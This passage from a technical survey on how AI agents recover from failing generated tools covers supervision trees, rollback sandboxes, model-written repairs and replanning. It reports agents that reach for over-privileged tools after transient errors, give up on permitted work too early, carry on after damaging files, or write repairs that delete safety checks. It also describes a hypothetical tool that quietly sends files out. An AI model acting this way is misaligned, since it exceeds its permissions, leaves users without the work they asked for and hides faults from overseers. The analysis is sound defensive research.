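| 5 | 1 hour | 12 minutes |

Counting restarts over a long period can make a supervisor give up because of unrelated crashes. With a limit of 5 restarts in an hour, a supervisor that has handled a burst of five crashes will give up if one unrelated crash follows 50 minutes later. Limits also multiply across levels. If two levels of supervisors each allow 10 restarts, a process below them can restart about 100 times before the top level gives up.

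Whether a process reaches the limit therefore depends on how quickly it fails, which is a poor guide to whether another attempt could succeed. Version A crashes on an empty file. If that file comes first in the folder, the tool crashes at once and soon reaches a limit of 3 in 10 seconds. If it comes after several hundred invoices that take 30 seconds to read, the tool never reaches the limit and reads the same invoices again on every attempt. A cap on the total number of attempts would avoid this problem, but it would not suit a server that should run for years and may crash now and then.

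When a supervisor gives up on restarting a faulty tool, it stops all its children, including the healthy tools. If the level above then restarts the supervisor, the children on its original list come back, but any added while the system was running are lost, according to the Erlang/OTP documentation. Those lost children would normally include all of an agent's generated tools.

### What happened in a telephone switch

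Armstrong meant the supervision tree to restart failed processes and also to fall back on simpler tasks when a system cannot perform the original one. The level above should attempt the simpler task with simpler software, which is more likely to work. For example, an agent that could not total the invoices might list the files so that the user could add up the amounts.

The main evidence comes from the AXD301, an Ericsson switch with more than a million lines of Erlang code. Its designers only partly used the idea of falling back to simpler tasks. Its 11 supervision trees were mostly flat, for a reason Armstrong sums up as "Cascading restarts do not work". The chief software architect had found that restarting a failed process often worked, but when it didn't, restarting the level above generally didn't help either.

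Armstrong also examined reports in Ericsson's fault database. In one, a test of one processor taking over from another produced several error reports while traffic continued normally. The engineers left the fault in existing versions, partly because it had caused no obvious harm. In another, code that collected performance measurements kept crashing because a function had no instructions for the values it received. The report states that the measurement failed and the crashes stopped after the measurements were turned off, though Armstrong presents this as a successful recovery. Containment had protected the rest of the switch, but a person had to deal with the deterministic fault.

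This is good evidence that supervision can keep a large system running through obvious failures, but weaker evidence about failures that are hard to notice, because people usually add a fault to such a database only after they see a symptom.

### Supervision in published agent systems

Several agent systems have adopted parts of Erlang's scheme. They differ mainly in whether the runtime, a developer's code, another model or a person determines what happens after a process fails.

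Jido, a framework that runs agents on Erlang's virtual machine, adopts the scheme most directly. Each agent has its own process under an ordinary Erlang supervisor, with the usual restart limits and escalation. In the example on the project's website, a customer-support agent and a billing agent run under one_for_one. If the support agent crashes, the supervisor restarts it with a fresh state while the billing agent continues. Jido's core packages are still in beta. The website invites developers to crash one agent and watch it recover, which shows how recovery works but not how often it helps with real failures. A generated tool that crashes inside the agent's process would also crash the agent, unless a developer gave the tool its own process.

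*Turn* (Kizito, 2026) presents a new programming language for agents. When one of two linked processes ends, the runtime puts a message with the exit reason in the other's mailbox, and the developer writes the recovery as ordinary program code. In the main example, which analyses an investment, a "committee chair" process starts two analyst processes and receives a message if either crashes. Kizito's five sets of experiments cover credentials, confidence scores, context, memory and saved state, but not crash recovery.

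Turn also checks the output of language models. If a program requests a record with certain fields, the runtime compares the model's answer with the required structure and by default allows three retries before it raises an error. This catches malformed answers but not wrong values of the right type, such as an incorrect total. Programs can also branch on the model's reported confidence, for instance by using a fixed verdict when confidence is below 0.7. For providers that report no confidence score, Turn substitutes 0.5, so a program with that threshold would always use the fixed verdict.

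An endless loop could be harder to handle in Turn than in Erlang. Turn's scheduler, as Kizito describes it, runs each unit of work without interruption until the unit finishes or suspends itself. A loop that did neither would produce no exit message.

*Quine* (Ke, 2026) builds on the operating system instead of on a programming language. Each agent is a process that can start others like it. The kernel can kill a process that exceeds its limits. When a child agent ends, its parent receives an exit status (0 for success, 1 to 255 for failure) and can read the child's error messages. The parent, also driven by a language model, decides whether to retry, skip the task or pass the problem upward.

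The model inside a Quine agent also chooses that agent's exit status. If the kernel kills a process, the parent can detect this without relying on the child's model, but a status of 0 means only that the child's model judged its work successful. Ke offers demonstrations, not benchmarks. In one, an agent limited to eight turns searched 1,000 files by starting 10 others, some of which started more, for 36 sessions in all. This shows that a tree of agents can divide up work, but it did not test recovery.

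*Fluid Structure, Rigid Record* (Zhu, 2026) describes a framework published in August 2026 that puts a human at the top of the supervision tree. A temporary worker answers to a specialist agent that leads the task, the specialist answers to reviewers, and the reviewers answer to a person. The framework adopts Erlang's three restart strategies and its restart limit, provisionally set at 3. A worker that exceeds the limit triggers an escalation that includes a claim about the problem, the evidence, a confidence level and the cost so far.

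Zhu also classifies errors before any restart. A worker may retry after a transient error, such as a timeout, but it reports a deterministic error, such as a missing permission, straight up the tree without retrying the same route. This avoids the wasted restarts that Erlang's limit allows, if the classification is correct. When the human is away, only reversible work of a type approved in advance continues. For riskier decisions, the system either waits or stops the task. Zhu has built a prototype and run small tests, but makes no broad claims about performance.

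A person at the top can supply knowledge that the agents lack, such as whether the user wanted dollars converted to euros. The benefit depends on how many cases arrive and how carefully the person reads them. As with Claude Code's permission prompts, the person may read less carefully as the requests multiply. Zhu's escalations contain more evidence than a permission prompt, so they take longer to read.

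### Fixed rules or a language model

Erlang's supervisors follow fixed rules based on restart counts and times, so the same events always produce the same response. They check whether an exit was normal but do not otherwise interpret the exit reason. In version A, such a supervisor can only restart the tool or give up, even if the error message names the empty file.

A model acting as supervisor can read the error message. It could then remove the empty file from the input, ask the user about it, or recognise at once that retrying is pointless. This matters most for deterministic faults, which restarting cannot fix.

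However, a model is slower and less predictable. Kizito measured about 2.2 microseconds to start a process in Turn and estimates that a request to a language model takes 100 milliseconds to 5 seconds. That delay is tolerable when one tool fails but less so when hundreds fail together. A model may also misread a failure or keep retrying when success is unlikely. If the same model wrote the tool, it may repeat the misunderstanding that caused the fault, so Zhu suggests using different model families or conventional checks where shared blind spots matter. A model that reads error messages can also be influenced by them, so a hostile tool could use its messages to influence how its failure is handled, which would not work against a rule that only counts restarts.

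Armstrong's principle that simpler software should handle the fallback is another argument for fixed rules, because a language model near the top of a supervision tree puts the least predictable component where the design calls for the most dependable one.

Zhu divides supervision between a conventional program and a model-driven agent. The program grants each worker a lease, which is a temporary set of permissions for one task. The worker must send regular heartbeats, signals that it is still active. If the heartbeats stop or the time or budget runs out, the program closes the lease and the worker loses its permissions, regardless of any model's judgment. The supervising agent checks samples of the work for problems. It can raise a flag or halt a task, but it cannot alter the work or approve a replacement. A mistaken model could still stop useful work or miss a bad result, but it could not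 keep a worker going after its lease ends.

### What a supervisor sees of the invoice tool

A supervisor with fixed rules has three sources of information about a worker: its exit, a deadline and its heartbeats. Armstrong observes that the runtime cannot tell what counts as an error and "just runs code". The table shows what the supervisor would observe from each version of the invoice tool, assuming that each version runs once in its own process and that the supervisor restarts it only after an abnormal exit.

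| Version | What reaches the supervisor | Response under fixed rules | What a model might add |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: crashes | An abnormal exit, with the reason | Restarts it until the limit, if the crashes come quickly enough | Could read the reason and deal with the empty file |
| B: never finishes | Nothing, until a deadline passes or heartbeats stop | Kills it and starts it again | Could judge from a log whether it is slow or stuck |
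| C: wrong total | A normal exit | None | Could notice the mixed currencies if it read the invoices |
| D: sends the files | A normal exit | None | Could notice the transfer if it read the code or a network log |

Version B needs more than a deadline. Armstrong recommends treating a time limit as a condition that the program must meet, so that exceeding it raises an exception like any other error. With a deadline of 300 seconds, as in the *CUAWright* harness, the supervisor would restart version B every 300 seconds. A limit of 3 restarts in 10 seconds would never be reached, so the supervisor would keep restarting the tool indefinitely. For the supervisor to give up at the fourth timeout, the limit's period would have to be longer than 900 seconds.

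Heartbeats can reveal a stuck tool sooner, but they show only that the code sending them is still running. If version B sends heartbeats from its infinite loop or from a separate thread, they will continue even though the tool is making no progress.

This supervisor can't distinguish versions C and D from a correct tool. Zhu's supervising agent can also plant known defects in test tasks and see whether anyone catches them. A test folder containing an invoice in dollars would expose version C, if whoever prepared the folder had thought of currencies. It would not expose version D, which would return the right total for that folder.

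## Restart and rollback: which state is discarded and which is kept

A supervisor usually restarts a program that crashes. The new copy runs the same code, so it can succeed only if something else has changed. A restart clears the program's memory but leaves nearly everything else as it was. Rollback goes further and returns files, memory or the model's context to a checkpoint, a state the system saved earlier.

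### Why a second attempt can work

The case for restarting depends on Gray's conjecture that most faults in well-tested software are transient. He called these faults Heisenbugs, because they tend to vanish when someone looks for them, and called faults that recur reliably Bohrbugs.

Besides his own count of one recurring fault in 132, Gray cited a study of the operating system MVS. About 90% of the software faults in its system code had a recovery routine, and those routines kept the system running 76% of the time. The gap between the two results suggests that the share of recoverable faults varies a good deal between systems. About a third of the 166 failures reported over seven months to Tandem Computers, Gray's employer, came from new products with a recurring problem, which gives some idea of what to expect from new code.

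The share of faults that are deterministic limits how much retries can help. If each retry fails with probability p, independently of the others, k retries all fail with probability p^k. At p = 0.2, three retries all fail 0.8% of the time. A deterministic fault has p = 1, so no number of retries helps.

A supervisor doesn't know in advance which sort of fault it is facing. Suppose that a fraction q of failures come from deterministic faults and that the rest share the same p. The probability that a failure outlasts k retries is then

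q + (1 − q)p^k

and, by Bayes' rule, the probability that such a failure is deterministic is

q / (q + (1 − q)p^k).

The table applies these formulas to invented values. Transient faults have p = 0.2 throughout, and deterministic faults cause 1% of failures in well-tested software and 60% in newly generated tools.

| Failed retries | Tested software: still failing | Tested software: chance the fault is deterministic | New tools: still failing | New tools: chance the fault is deterministic |
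|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1% | 100% | 60% |
| 1 | 20.8% | 4.8% | 68.0% | 88.2% |
| 2 | 5.0% | 20.2% | 61.6% | 97.4% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 55.8% | 60.3% | 99.5% |

In the tested software, even a third retry is worth making. With new tools, the first retry resolves most of the failures that retrying can resolve, and if it fails, that is already strong evidence of a deterministic fault. This is a reason for a supervisor to use a low restart limit with generated tools.

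The formulas assume that retries fail independently, but retries a second apart rarely do. A disk that was full a moment ago is probably still full, so the chance that three quick retries all fail is higher than p³, and waiting longer between attempts helps.

### What a failed program leaves behind

A retry can also do harm if the first attempt changed something before it failed. Suppose the invoice tool moves each invoice to a "processed" folder after adding it to the total, and a lost network connection stops it after 40 of 100 invoices. The restarted tool finds the remaining 60, adds them up and exits normally. The first attempt failed visibly, but now the total omits 40 invoices and no error shows that it's wrong.

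Gray saw the same problem in the simplest kind of backup process, which takes over a half-changed database with "amnesia" about what its failed partner was doing. His remedy was the transaction, a group of operations that either all take effect or none do. When a process fails, the system undoes every change from its unfinished transactions and restarts the work from the original request. For the invoice tool, that would mean returning the 40 files to their folder before the second attempt.

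### Crash-only software and microreboots

Some programs are designed to be safe to restart at any moment. *Microreboot* (Candea, Kawamoto and colleagues, 2004) tested one such design, called crash-only software. A crash-only application consists of small components that hold no important data. Data that must survive a restart is kept in dedicated stores, such as a transactional database, that keep it consistent. Components hold no direct references to one another, requests have time limits so that callers can retry them, and components hold resources on leases that expire. A recovery program can then perform a microreboot, destroying and recreating one component while the others keep working.

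The researchers converted an online auction application to this design and ran it under a load of 500 simulated users. These are the average recovery times:

| What restarts | Time |
|---|---|
| One component | 0.41 to 0.60 seconds |
| A group of five interdependent components | 0.83 seconds |
| The web interface | 1.03 seconds |
| The whole application | 7.70 seconds |
| The server process, with the application | 19.08 seconds |

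In one experiment, three faults were injected, one every ten minutes. Restarting the server process after each fault led to 11,752 failed requests, while using microreboots led to 233, 98% fewer. The recovery program tried the smallest restart first and moved on to larger ones only if the symptoms continued. If no restart worked, or the same pattern of failure kept returning, it notified a person.

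A restart that loses little work also does little harm when it is triggered by mistake. Candea and colleagues calculated that microreboots would lose fewer requests than process restarts even if 98% of the alarms that triggered them were false. A supervisor in a system that uses microreboots can therefore restart a component that looks stuck without first confirming that it is. An agent's supervisor could treat version B the same way if the tool had little unfinished work to lose.

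The results apply less well to faults in the code itself. Microreboots cured infinite loops in these tests, but the researchers had injected the loops from outside, so a restart removed the cause. Version B's loop is part of its code and would return after a restart. *Crash-Only Software and Microreboot* (Candea, 2005) reports that microreboots cut unavailability by a factor of 50 without fixing any bugs, but lists as one limit that they cure only transient failures.

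Wrong data was harder still to handle. When the researchers replaced stored values with plausible but incorrect ones, for example by swapping two users' identifiers, a restart usually got the service running again, but the database often needed manual repair. Restarting the whole server process was no better. To detect subtle errors such as an altered bid, the researchers had to send every request to a second, healthy copy of the application and compare the answers. A tool that an agent has just written has no healthy copy, so this check would not catch version C.

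Crash-only design also has a cost that its developers acknowledge. The more state a program keeps outside itself, the less a restart cleans.

### Four kinds of state in an agent

Most of what matters to an agent lies outside the process that runs a tool. Restarting that process affects only the first of four kinds of state:

- Process memory holds the tool's variables, open files and partial results. A restart discards all of it, including any corrupted values.
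- Files and databases keep whatever the tool wrote before it failed. A transactional database will undo an unfinished transaction, but ordinary files stay half-changed.
- The model's context keeps the record of the attempt, along with any wrong conclusion the model drew from it. Restarting the agent itself would clear the context unless the harness had saved a copy.
- The tool library keeps the tool, so the next attempt loads the same faulty code.

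*End-User Effects of Microreboots in Three-Tiered Internet Systems* points out that a restart is logically a return to a checkpoint, the program's starting state. That state is safe because it cannot contain later errors. A more recent checkpoint preserves more work but may also preserve the error, so an agent that rolls back needs some idea of when the error began. The paper also notes that earlier researchers tried to recover programs from general-purpose checkpoints and succeeded with relatively few existing applications.

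### Undoing a command that fails

*Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (Yan, December 2025) applies the idea of a transaction to an agent's shell commands. The sandbox runs read-only commands directly and blocks those on a list of destructive ones. Before any other command, it copies the project folder. If the command returns a non-zero exit code, which signals failure, the sandbox restores the copy. If the code is zero, it deletes the copy and keeps the changes.

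Yan tested the prototype with a very small language model (about 26 million parameters) and a Python project of about 250 megabytes. He ran 20 attempts in each of four categories: read-only commands, destructive commands, changes that failed and changes that succeeded. The sandbox handled all 80 correctly. Even if the attempts were independent, 20 successes out of 20 in a category would be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true failure rate of up to about 14%.

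Installing a software package took 4.69 seconds without the sandbox and 6.51 seconds with it, an increase of about 39%, although Yan gives the overhead as 14.5%. Most of the extra time is spent copying the folder, so the delay would be longer for a larger project.

The sandbox would handle version A well, because a crash produces a non-zero exit code and the sandbox would then discard any half-finished changes. Versions C and D exit with zero, so the sandbox would keep their changes and delete the copy that could have reversed them. Version B would produce no exit code until something else stopped it.

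### Restoring files and memory together

Some programs, such as servers and interactive Python sessions, keep running between commands. Dong, Du and colleagues (2026) explain in *DeltaBox* that if only the files are restored, such a program still holds in memory file contents that no longer exist. Restoring only the program leaves it with memory that doesn't match the files, which have since changed.

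DeltaBox is a sandbox that saves a process's memory and files at the same moment, between two actions, when no file is half-written. It is fast because it saves only what has changed. In the coding tasks that Dong and colleagues measured, an average step changed 12.2% of the process's memory and about 0.005% of its file data. To save files, the sandbox freezes the current layer of changes and places an empty layer on top. It restores them by switching to an earlier set of layers. To save memory, it keeps a frozen duplicate of the process, which shares memory with the original until one of them changes something. It restores memory by starting a new process from the duplicate.

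The researchers compared DeltaBox with two existing sandbox products, E2B and CubeSandbox, and with a method that copies the files back and repeats all the earlier commands:

| Method | Time to save | Time to go back |
|---|---|---|
| Copying files and repeating commands | 313 milliseconds, once per task | 14,221 milliseconds |
| CubeSandbox | 840 milliseconds | 644 milliseconds |
| E2B | 1,072 milliseconds | 425 milliseconds |
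| DeltaBox | 10.83 milliseconds | 1.86 milliseconds |

DeltaBox saves the agent's state while the agent is waiting for the model's next response, so saving doesn't delay the agent. The speed matters most for agents that explore several solutions and keep returning to earlier points. Such an agent saved its state 26 times and restored an earlier one 28 times per task on average. Saving and restoring took over 40% of the running time with each of the two products and 1 to 2% with DeltaBox.

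That makes it practical to test a new tool and then erase the test's effects. DeltaBox already does this when it evaluates code. It saves the state, runs the tests, records the result and restores the saved state, which removes any temporary files the tests created.

DeltaBox is faster partly because it separates attempts less strictly. It runs many alternative attempts inside one virtual machine, where they share a kernel, while the two products normally give each attempt its own machine. It also restores only the files in the task's repository, so rolling back would not undo changes to a tool library stored elsewhere. The timings don't measure whether an agent will recognise when it should roll back.

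### Holding changes back until someone has looked

Coding agents often fail to recognise that they have misused files. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines 290 public reports of such misuse, dated between February 2024 and March 2026. It classes 158 as confirmed incidents, 49 as demonstrated attacks and 83 as weaknesses with no demonstrated harm. In 68% of the incident and attack reports that described the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing were wrong.

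Of the cases where recoverability is known, 40% were unrecoverable, 29% took substantial effort to repair and 31% were easy to repair. Public reports can't show how often agents damage files, because nobody counts the uneventful sessions and people are probably more likely to write about a lost disk than a file they restored in a minute. But the reports do show that ordinary backups and version control are often not enough. In 42% of the incidents and attacks, the harm reached beyond the project folder, where the project's version control doesn't track files.

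Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a filesystem that sits between the agent and the user's real files. The agent sees its changes as if they had taken effect, but YoloFS stores them separately until the user accepts them. The agent cannot accept them itself. After each command, YoloFS takes a snapshot and shows the agent which files the command created, changed or deleted. The agent can return to an earlier snapshot. YoloFS keeps the changes abandoned in a rollback, so the user can see what went wrong and the agent can reverse a mistaken rollback.

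The researchers tested this on 11 small projects in which a routine command did hidden damage, such as a code checker that deleted source files. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten of the projects and asked the user first in the other. With YoloFS, Claude Code detected and undid the damage in eight, without being told to look for it.

In the remaining three, Claude Code saw the changes but accepted them because they looked like part of the job. One command copied the source code to a staging folder and then deleted the original, which the agent took for normal deployment. The changes would not reach the real files unless the user approved them. A list of changed files therefore exposes damage that looks out of place, but it helps less when the damage resembles the expected result. Version C changes no files, so the list would be empty.

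YoloFS's protection required little attention from users. On 112 routine file tasks, Claude Code succeeded 99% of the time with YoloFS and 98% without it, and YoloFS reduced the average number of interruptions per task from 0.9 to 0.4. This count excludes the final review of the changes, which is extra work.

### Rewinding the model's context as well

Restoring the files doesn't remove a wrong idea from the model's context. An agent may have spent 50 steps on a mistaken diagnosis, and every later decision takes those steps as input. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system whose checkpoints each save the context and the state of the working folder at the same step. When the agent judges that it is stuck, it chooses an earlier checkpoint and writes a note about what it has learned. The system restores both parts of the checkpoint and adds the note to the restored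 context.

To test it, Zhuang and colleagues built MettleBench, a set of 82 engineering tasks. Each task has a hidden, ordered checklist of 5 to 12 requirements. When the agent submits its work, a program checks it against the list and describes the first requirement that fails. The run ends in failure if the program reports the same requirement five times in a row.

The researchers compared four strategies. An agent could continue from where it was, restart from the original files with notes on its failed attempts, continue with a second model reviewing every action for safety, or rewind. The table gives the share of tasks completed, averaged over three runs:

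| Strategy | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | 62.2% | 33.7% |
| Restart with notes | 78.0% | 43.1% |
| Safety review | 34.1% | 36.2% |
| Rewind | 87.8% | 51.2% |

Restarting with notes did well here, but it discards good work along with bad. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing set of 89 tasks, restarting with notes completed 70.8% of the tasks, continuing completed 78.7%, and rewinding completed 83.1%.

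The low score for safety review is weak evidence against reviewing actions, because the reviewer was a small model that also blocked an action whenever its own answer was unreadable. The benchmark also measures how much work was completed and doesn't count harm avoided.

One task shows how the strategies differ. The agent had to repair a library for astronomical image files and then catalogue a set of images, six of them deliberately malformed, without altering the originals. The continuing agent repaired the library but ran the cataloguing program with a setting that overwrote the six files, and it never recreated them exactly. Each restart restored the restarting agent's files but discarded its repairs, and it failed in 26 attempts. The rewinding agent made the same mistake as the continuing agent, then rewound to just before it ran the cataloguing program. It kept the repairs, recovered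 the six files and had a note warning it about the setting.

The researchers also removed one part of the system at a time, using GPT-5.4:

| What the system restores | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Files and context, with a note | 87.8% |
| Files only, with a note | 65.9% |
| Files and context, without a note | 51.2% |
| Context only, with a note | 43.9% |

Two of these partial versions did worse than continuing without a rollback. When only the context is rolled back, it no longer matches the files, which the discarded actions have changed. DeltaBox avoids a similar mismatch between files and memory.

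The result without a note fits the arithmetic of retries, because the model ran at temperature zero, a setting at which it picks the most probable next word each time. Given the same context and files, it tends to make the same choice again, so its mistake behaves almost like a deterministic fault. The note changes the input, so the second attempt may go differently.

A separate test used two identical copies of each of 50 failed runs. Agents that could only continue completed 8% of the runs, while agents that could rewind completed 30%.

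These comparisons did not limit time or computation, so some of the gain may come from the agents working longer. The agents also had a reliable checker that reported each failure, and Zhuang and colleagues acknowledge that their system depends on such outside checks to detect stalled runs. An agent totalling invoices normally has no such checker, so if it accepts version C's total, it has no reason to rewind.

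The next table compares what each approach restores. Restoring a folder would also restore a database stored as files in it, but not a database on another server.

| Approach | Process memory | Files | Model's context | Tool library |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restarting the tool | Starts afresh | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Yan's sandbox | Not restored | Project folder, after a non-zero exit code | Unchanged | Only if it is in that folder |
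| DeltaBox | Restored | Task repository | Only if the agent runs inside the saved process | Only if it is in that repository |
| YoloFS | Not restored | All changes the user has not yet accepted | Unchanged | Changes the user has not yet accepted |
| AgentRewind | Not restored | Working folder, with exceptions such as secrets | Restored, with a note | Only if it is in that folder |

### Effects that no rollback reaches

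All of these systems restore state on a machine they control, but they can't recall an email, reverse a payment or make someone forget a password. Rewinding can also lead an agent to repeat such actions. If an agent sends an email and then returns to an earlier checkpoint, its restored context contains no record of the email, so it may send another unless its note mentions the first. AgentRewind avoids repeating actions from before the checkpoint because it restores their results from a log instead of running them again.

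Some outside actions are harmless to repeat because they are idempotent, meaning that doing them twice has the same effect as doing them once. Dong and colleagues give the example of downloading a package. A payment is not naturally idempotent, but a service can make it so by giving each request a number and ignoring duplicates, as Gray described for messages between processes. This prevents a second payment but does not reverse the first.

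Another approach is to delay the action. YoloFS does this for files, and an agent's harness could hold outgoing emails until the work has passed its checks. However, an agent can't get a reply to an email that hasn't been sent, so delay works better for the last step of a task than for steps in the middle.

If the action has already happened, it can only be followed by a compensating action, which offsets the original without erasing it. Yan's example is an agent that rents a cloud server and then fails a later check. The sandbox would have to restore the local files and also tell the provider to shut the server down. Compensation requires a known offsetting action for everything the agent may do, such as a refund for a payment, but some actions, such as disclosing a customer's medical records, have none.

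YoloFS doesn't rely on rollback alone, because restoring a snapshot can't undo the leak of a secret. Such leaks made up 17% of the harmful operations in Zhong and colleagues' study. The filesystem therefore pauses a program that tries to open a sensitive file and asks the user for permission, naming the file. It denies access if nobody answers in time.

This would stop version D from reading saved passwords, but not from sending the invoices. The tool needs to read the invoices to add them up, so the user has good reason to allow that. Only a limit on where the tool can send data would then keep the invoices on the machine.

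## Repair and replanning: when recovery changes the program

Restarts and rollbacks leave the program unchanged, so a deterministic bug normally recurs after either one. An agent that can write code can also repair the program, by having the model rewrite the failing code, or replan, by abandoning the failing step and trying another way to reach its goal.

Version A of the invoice tool crashes on an empty file. A repair might add a line that skips empty files. An agent that replans might instead abandon the tool and take the total from the user's accounting program.

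### What a repair cures and what it gives up

A repair can fix a deterministic bug because it changes the code, but the model needs an error to guide the change. When version A crashes, the traceback (the list of function calls that led to the error) shows where it failed and why. Versions C and D finish without an error, so nothing prompts the model to repair them.

The drawback of changing the program is that earlier checks no longer apply to it. Shen and colleagues' system, for example, stores test results with each tool, but results from before a repair describe a different program. The model could also stop version A's crashes by adding an error handler that skips every unreadable file, including damaged invoices. The program would then leave out those invoices without signaling a failure.

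Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Runtime Error Healing in Real-World Repositories*, measured how often a related kind of repair works. They collected 265 crashes from 18 open-source projects, paused each program where it crashed, and let a model inspect its variables and run new code inside it. This changes the program's memory but not its source files, so the same input would crash the next run. Each crash came with a test that the developers' own fix passes. The best combination, OpenAI's Codex agent with the model GPT-5.6 Terra, got the interrupted operation to finish in 38.11% of cases but passed the test in only 28.68%, so about a quarter of the programs it kept running failed the test.

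Passing the test doesn't rule out side effects either. For example, when the image library Pillow stops at an incomplete image, an agent can switch on a global option to load such images. The program then continues, but Pillow also skips some later integrity checks. Tan and colleagues built a checker, HealGuard, that looks for ways a repair could affect operations that developers have marked as protected. It flagged 95 of the 545 runs that passed their tests (17.4%). Many of these may be false alarms, because in a separate set of constructed cases HealGuard caught all 342 unsafe repairs but also blocked 234 of 342 safe ones. However, some of the flagged repairs the researchers inspected did delete a cache file or disable later checks.

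A repair can also break something that worked before. *Does Fixing Break Security?* (Agyekum and Santos, 2026) studied models that repeatedly repaired configuration files for cloud services, with a scanner checking the files against security rules after each round. In 5.2% of 4,440 rounds, at least one rule went from passing everywhere to failing everywhere. A looser count, which includes rules that pass for one part of a configuration and fail for another, gives 24.8%. Agyekum and Santos prefer the strict figure because they attribute most of the difference to the way the scanner reports results. But the strict count would miss a repair that left one of two storage areas unencrypted, so the true rate is probably between the two. The models tested, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Mistral Large, are well behind current ones.

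Asking the model to be careful does not fully solve this. *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (2026) reports that repeated rewriting by GPT-4o, another older model, weakened security at a rate of 28.6% even when the prompts asked for stronger security. It describes the removal of input validation code as one way this happens.

An agent's own tests are weak evidence that its repair is right. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) examines 12 bugs that had simple fixes but that no agent in the study had solved. The best agents found the right file every time, but in 10 of the 12 cases they treated a symptom instead of the cause or misjudged how far the fix should extend. Their patches compiled and passed the agents' own tests. These bugs were chosen because every agent had failed on them, so they don't show how common the problem is.

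Having another model review repairs can help. In *SelfHeal* (2026), a system that repairs bugs in agent software, a reviewing model caught three wrong fixes, which the repairing model then corrected. With its best model, the system fixed 22 of 37 faulty pieces of code. *The Debugging Decay Index* (2025) found that repeated repair attempts lose effectiveness roughly exponentially, so they need a limit, as restarts do.

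### Wactorz: programs that a model writes and repairs

Kasnesis and colleagues combine repair with Erlang-style supervision in Wactorz, an open-source system that runs automations in places such as homes and factories, where software has to keep working for months. Its "agents" are mostly Python programs written by a model, so they are closer to long-running generated tools.

When a user asks Wactorz for an automation, a planning model divides the job into steps and writes a program for each one. Wactorz turns each program into an actor, a unit with its own message queue, and adds it to the running system. The programs communicate through named message channels. If a new program will read from an existing channel, Wactorz first gives the model a real message from that channel. This prevents a common fault in which one program sends a value labelled "temp" and another looks for "temperature".

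Before a program runs, a validator searches its code for dangerous operations, such as shell commands and file deletion, and blocks the program if it finds one. Another step corrects the most common mistake models make when calling Wactorz's own functions. According to the developer guide that Kasnesis and colleagues wrote for an earlier version, the validator warns about an infinite loop that never pauses but doesn't block it. Version B could contain such a loop. All the actors on a machine take turns within one Python process, so a loop that never gives up its turn could stall the others, and probably also the timer that should interrupt it.

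If a running program keeps raising errors, Wactorz sends the code and the traceback to the model, which writes a repaired version. Wactorz then swaps in the new code and saves it, so later restarts load the repaired program.

If a program crashes, the Wactorz supervisor restarts only that program and reloads its saved data. After several crashes in a row, the delay before each restart grows to minutes and eventually to an hour. Wactorz keeps restarting the program because most outages end, and if it stopped, the program would stay down until somebody noticed. The earlier guide instead describes a limit of three restarts. Growing delays suit transient faults, but a program with a deterministic fault that the model had failed to repair could keep crashing about 24 times a day. This would be a problem if the program sent a message or moved a file before each crash, because each restart could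 repeat the action.

Wactorz does not restart code that fails to compile, which is almost certainly a deterministic fault, and reports it to the user instead.

Kasnesis and colleagues demonstrated Wactorz with a laptop camera and a lamp. They asked for one program that turned on the lamp when the camera detected a person, and another that counted the detections, saved the count and divided it by zero once it reached 10. At 10, the counter raised the same error three times in four seconds. Wactorz requested a repair from the model, and the new version counted to 11 and 12 while the lamp kept working. A restart would not have helped, because the supervisor would have reloaded the count of 10 and the next detection would have triggered the division again. The full demonstration, which also moved the counter to a small separate computer, took under four minutes and cost $0.13 in model usage.

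The repaired counter no longer did what the user had asked, because the request had included the division. Kasnesis and colleagues acknowledge that a repair gets the program running again, but the program may no longer do what the user intended. They leave that judgement to the operator, who can read the saved code.

Unlike a division by zero, some errors are raised on purpose. Suppose a more careful version C of the tool stopped with an error whenever it found invoices in two currencies. This is the fail-fast behaviour that Gray recommended. A model asked to remove the error could delete the check, and the tool would then return the wrong total that the check was meant to prevent.

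Kasnesis and colleagues also say that the validator is not a sandbox, because it looks for listed patterns, which harmful code may not match. For isolation, they suggest running model-written programs in a container that holds none of the main system's credentials and can reach only the message service. They ran one scenario once and did not measure how often repairs succeed across models or types of fault. They nevertheless conclude that supervision makes model-written code "safe enough to run unattended", but one successful repair of a planted, easily detected fault is too little evidence for that.

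### Replanning towards more powerful tools

A repair leaves a new program that somebody can inspect, but replanning may leave only a different sequence of actions. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, tested how agents choose that sequence when a tool fails. Each of their 544 scenarios offers six simulated tools, three ordinary and three with broader powers, and any of them can complete the task. For example, an agent can change an employee's manager through the normal personnel system or by writing directly to the database, which bypasses the personnel system's checks. The first call to each ordinary tool returns a temporary error and the second succeeds, so the agent only needs to retry.

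Many agents chose a more powerful tool. GPT-5.2 chose one first in 5 scenarios, after trying one ordinary tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. With a more powerful tool, any later mistake can do more damage, even if the task goes well.

Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, ran the same scenarios on eight models and counted separately the tasks that agents completed without a powerful tool. These are the results for five of the models with an ordinary prompt:

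| Model | Completed the task | Completed it without a powerful tool | Used a powerful tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 99.4% | 11.8% | 87.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 96.0% | 18.8% | 77.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 92.8% | 5.5% | 87.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.9% | 50.9% | 16.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19.9% | 11.9% | 7.9% |

The researchers also tested one of the five models, Qwen3-30B-A3B, without tool failures. When every tool worked the first time, it used a powerful tool in only 6.1% of scenarios, so the failures caused most of its use of powerful tools.

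Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest completion rate because it usually tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the errors. It gave up too early, since a retry would have worked, but it rarely used authority it did not need.

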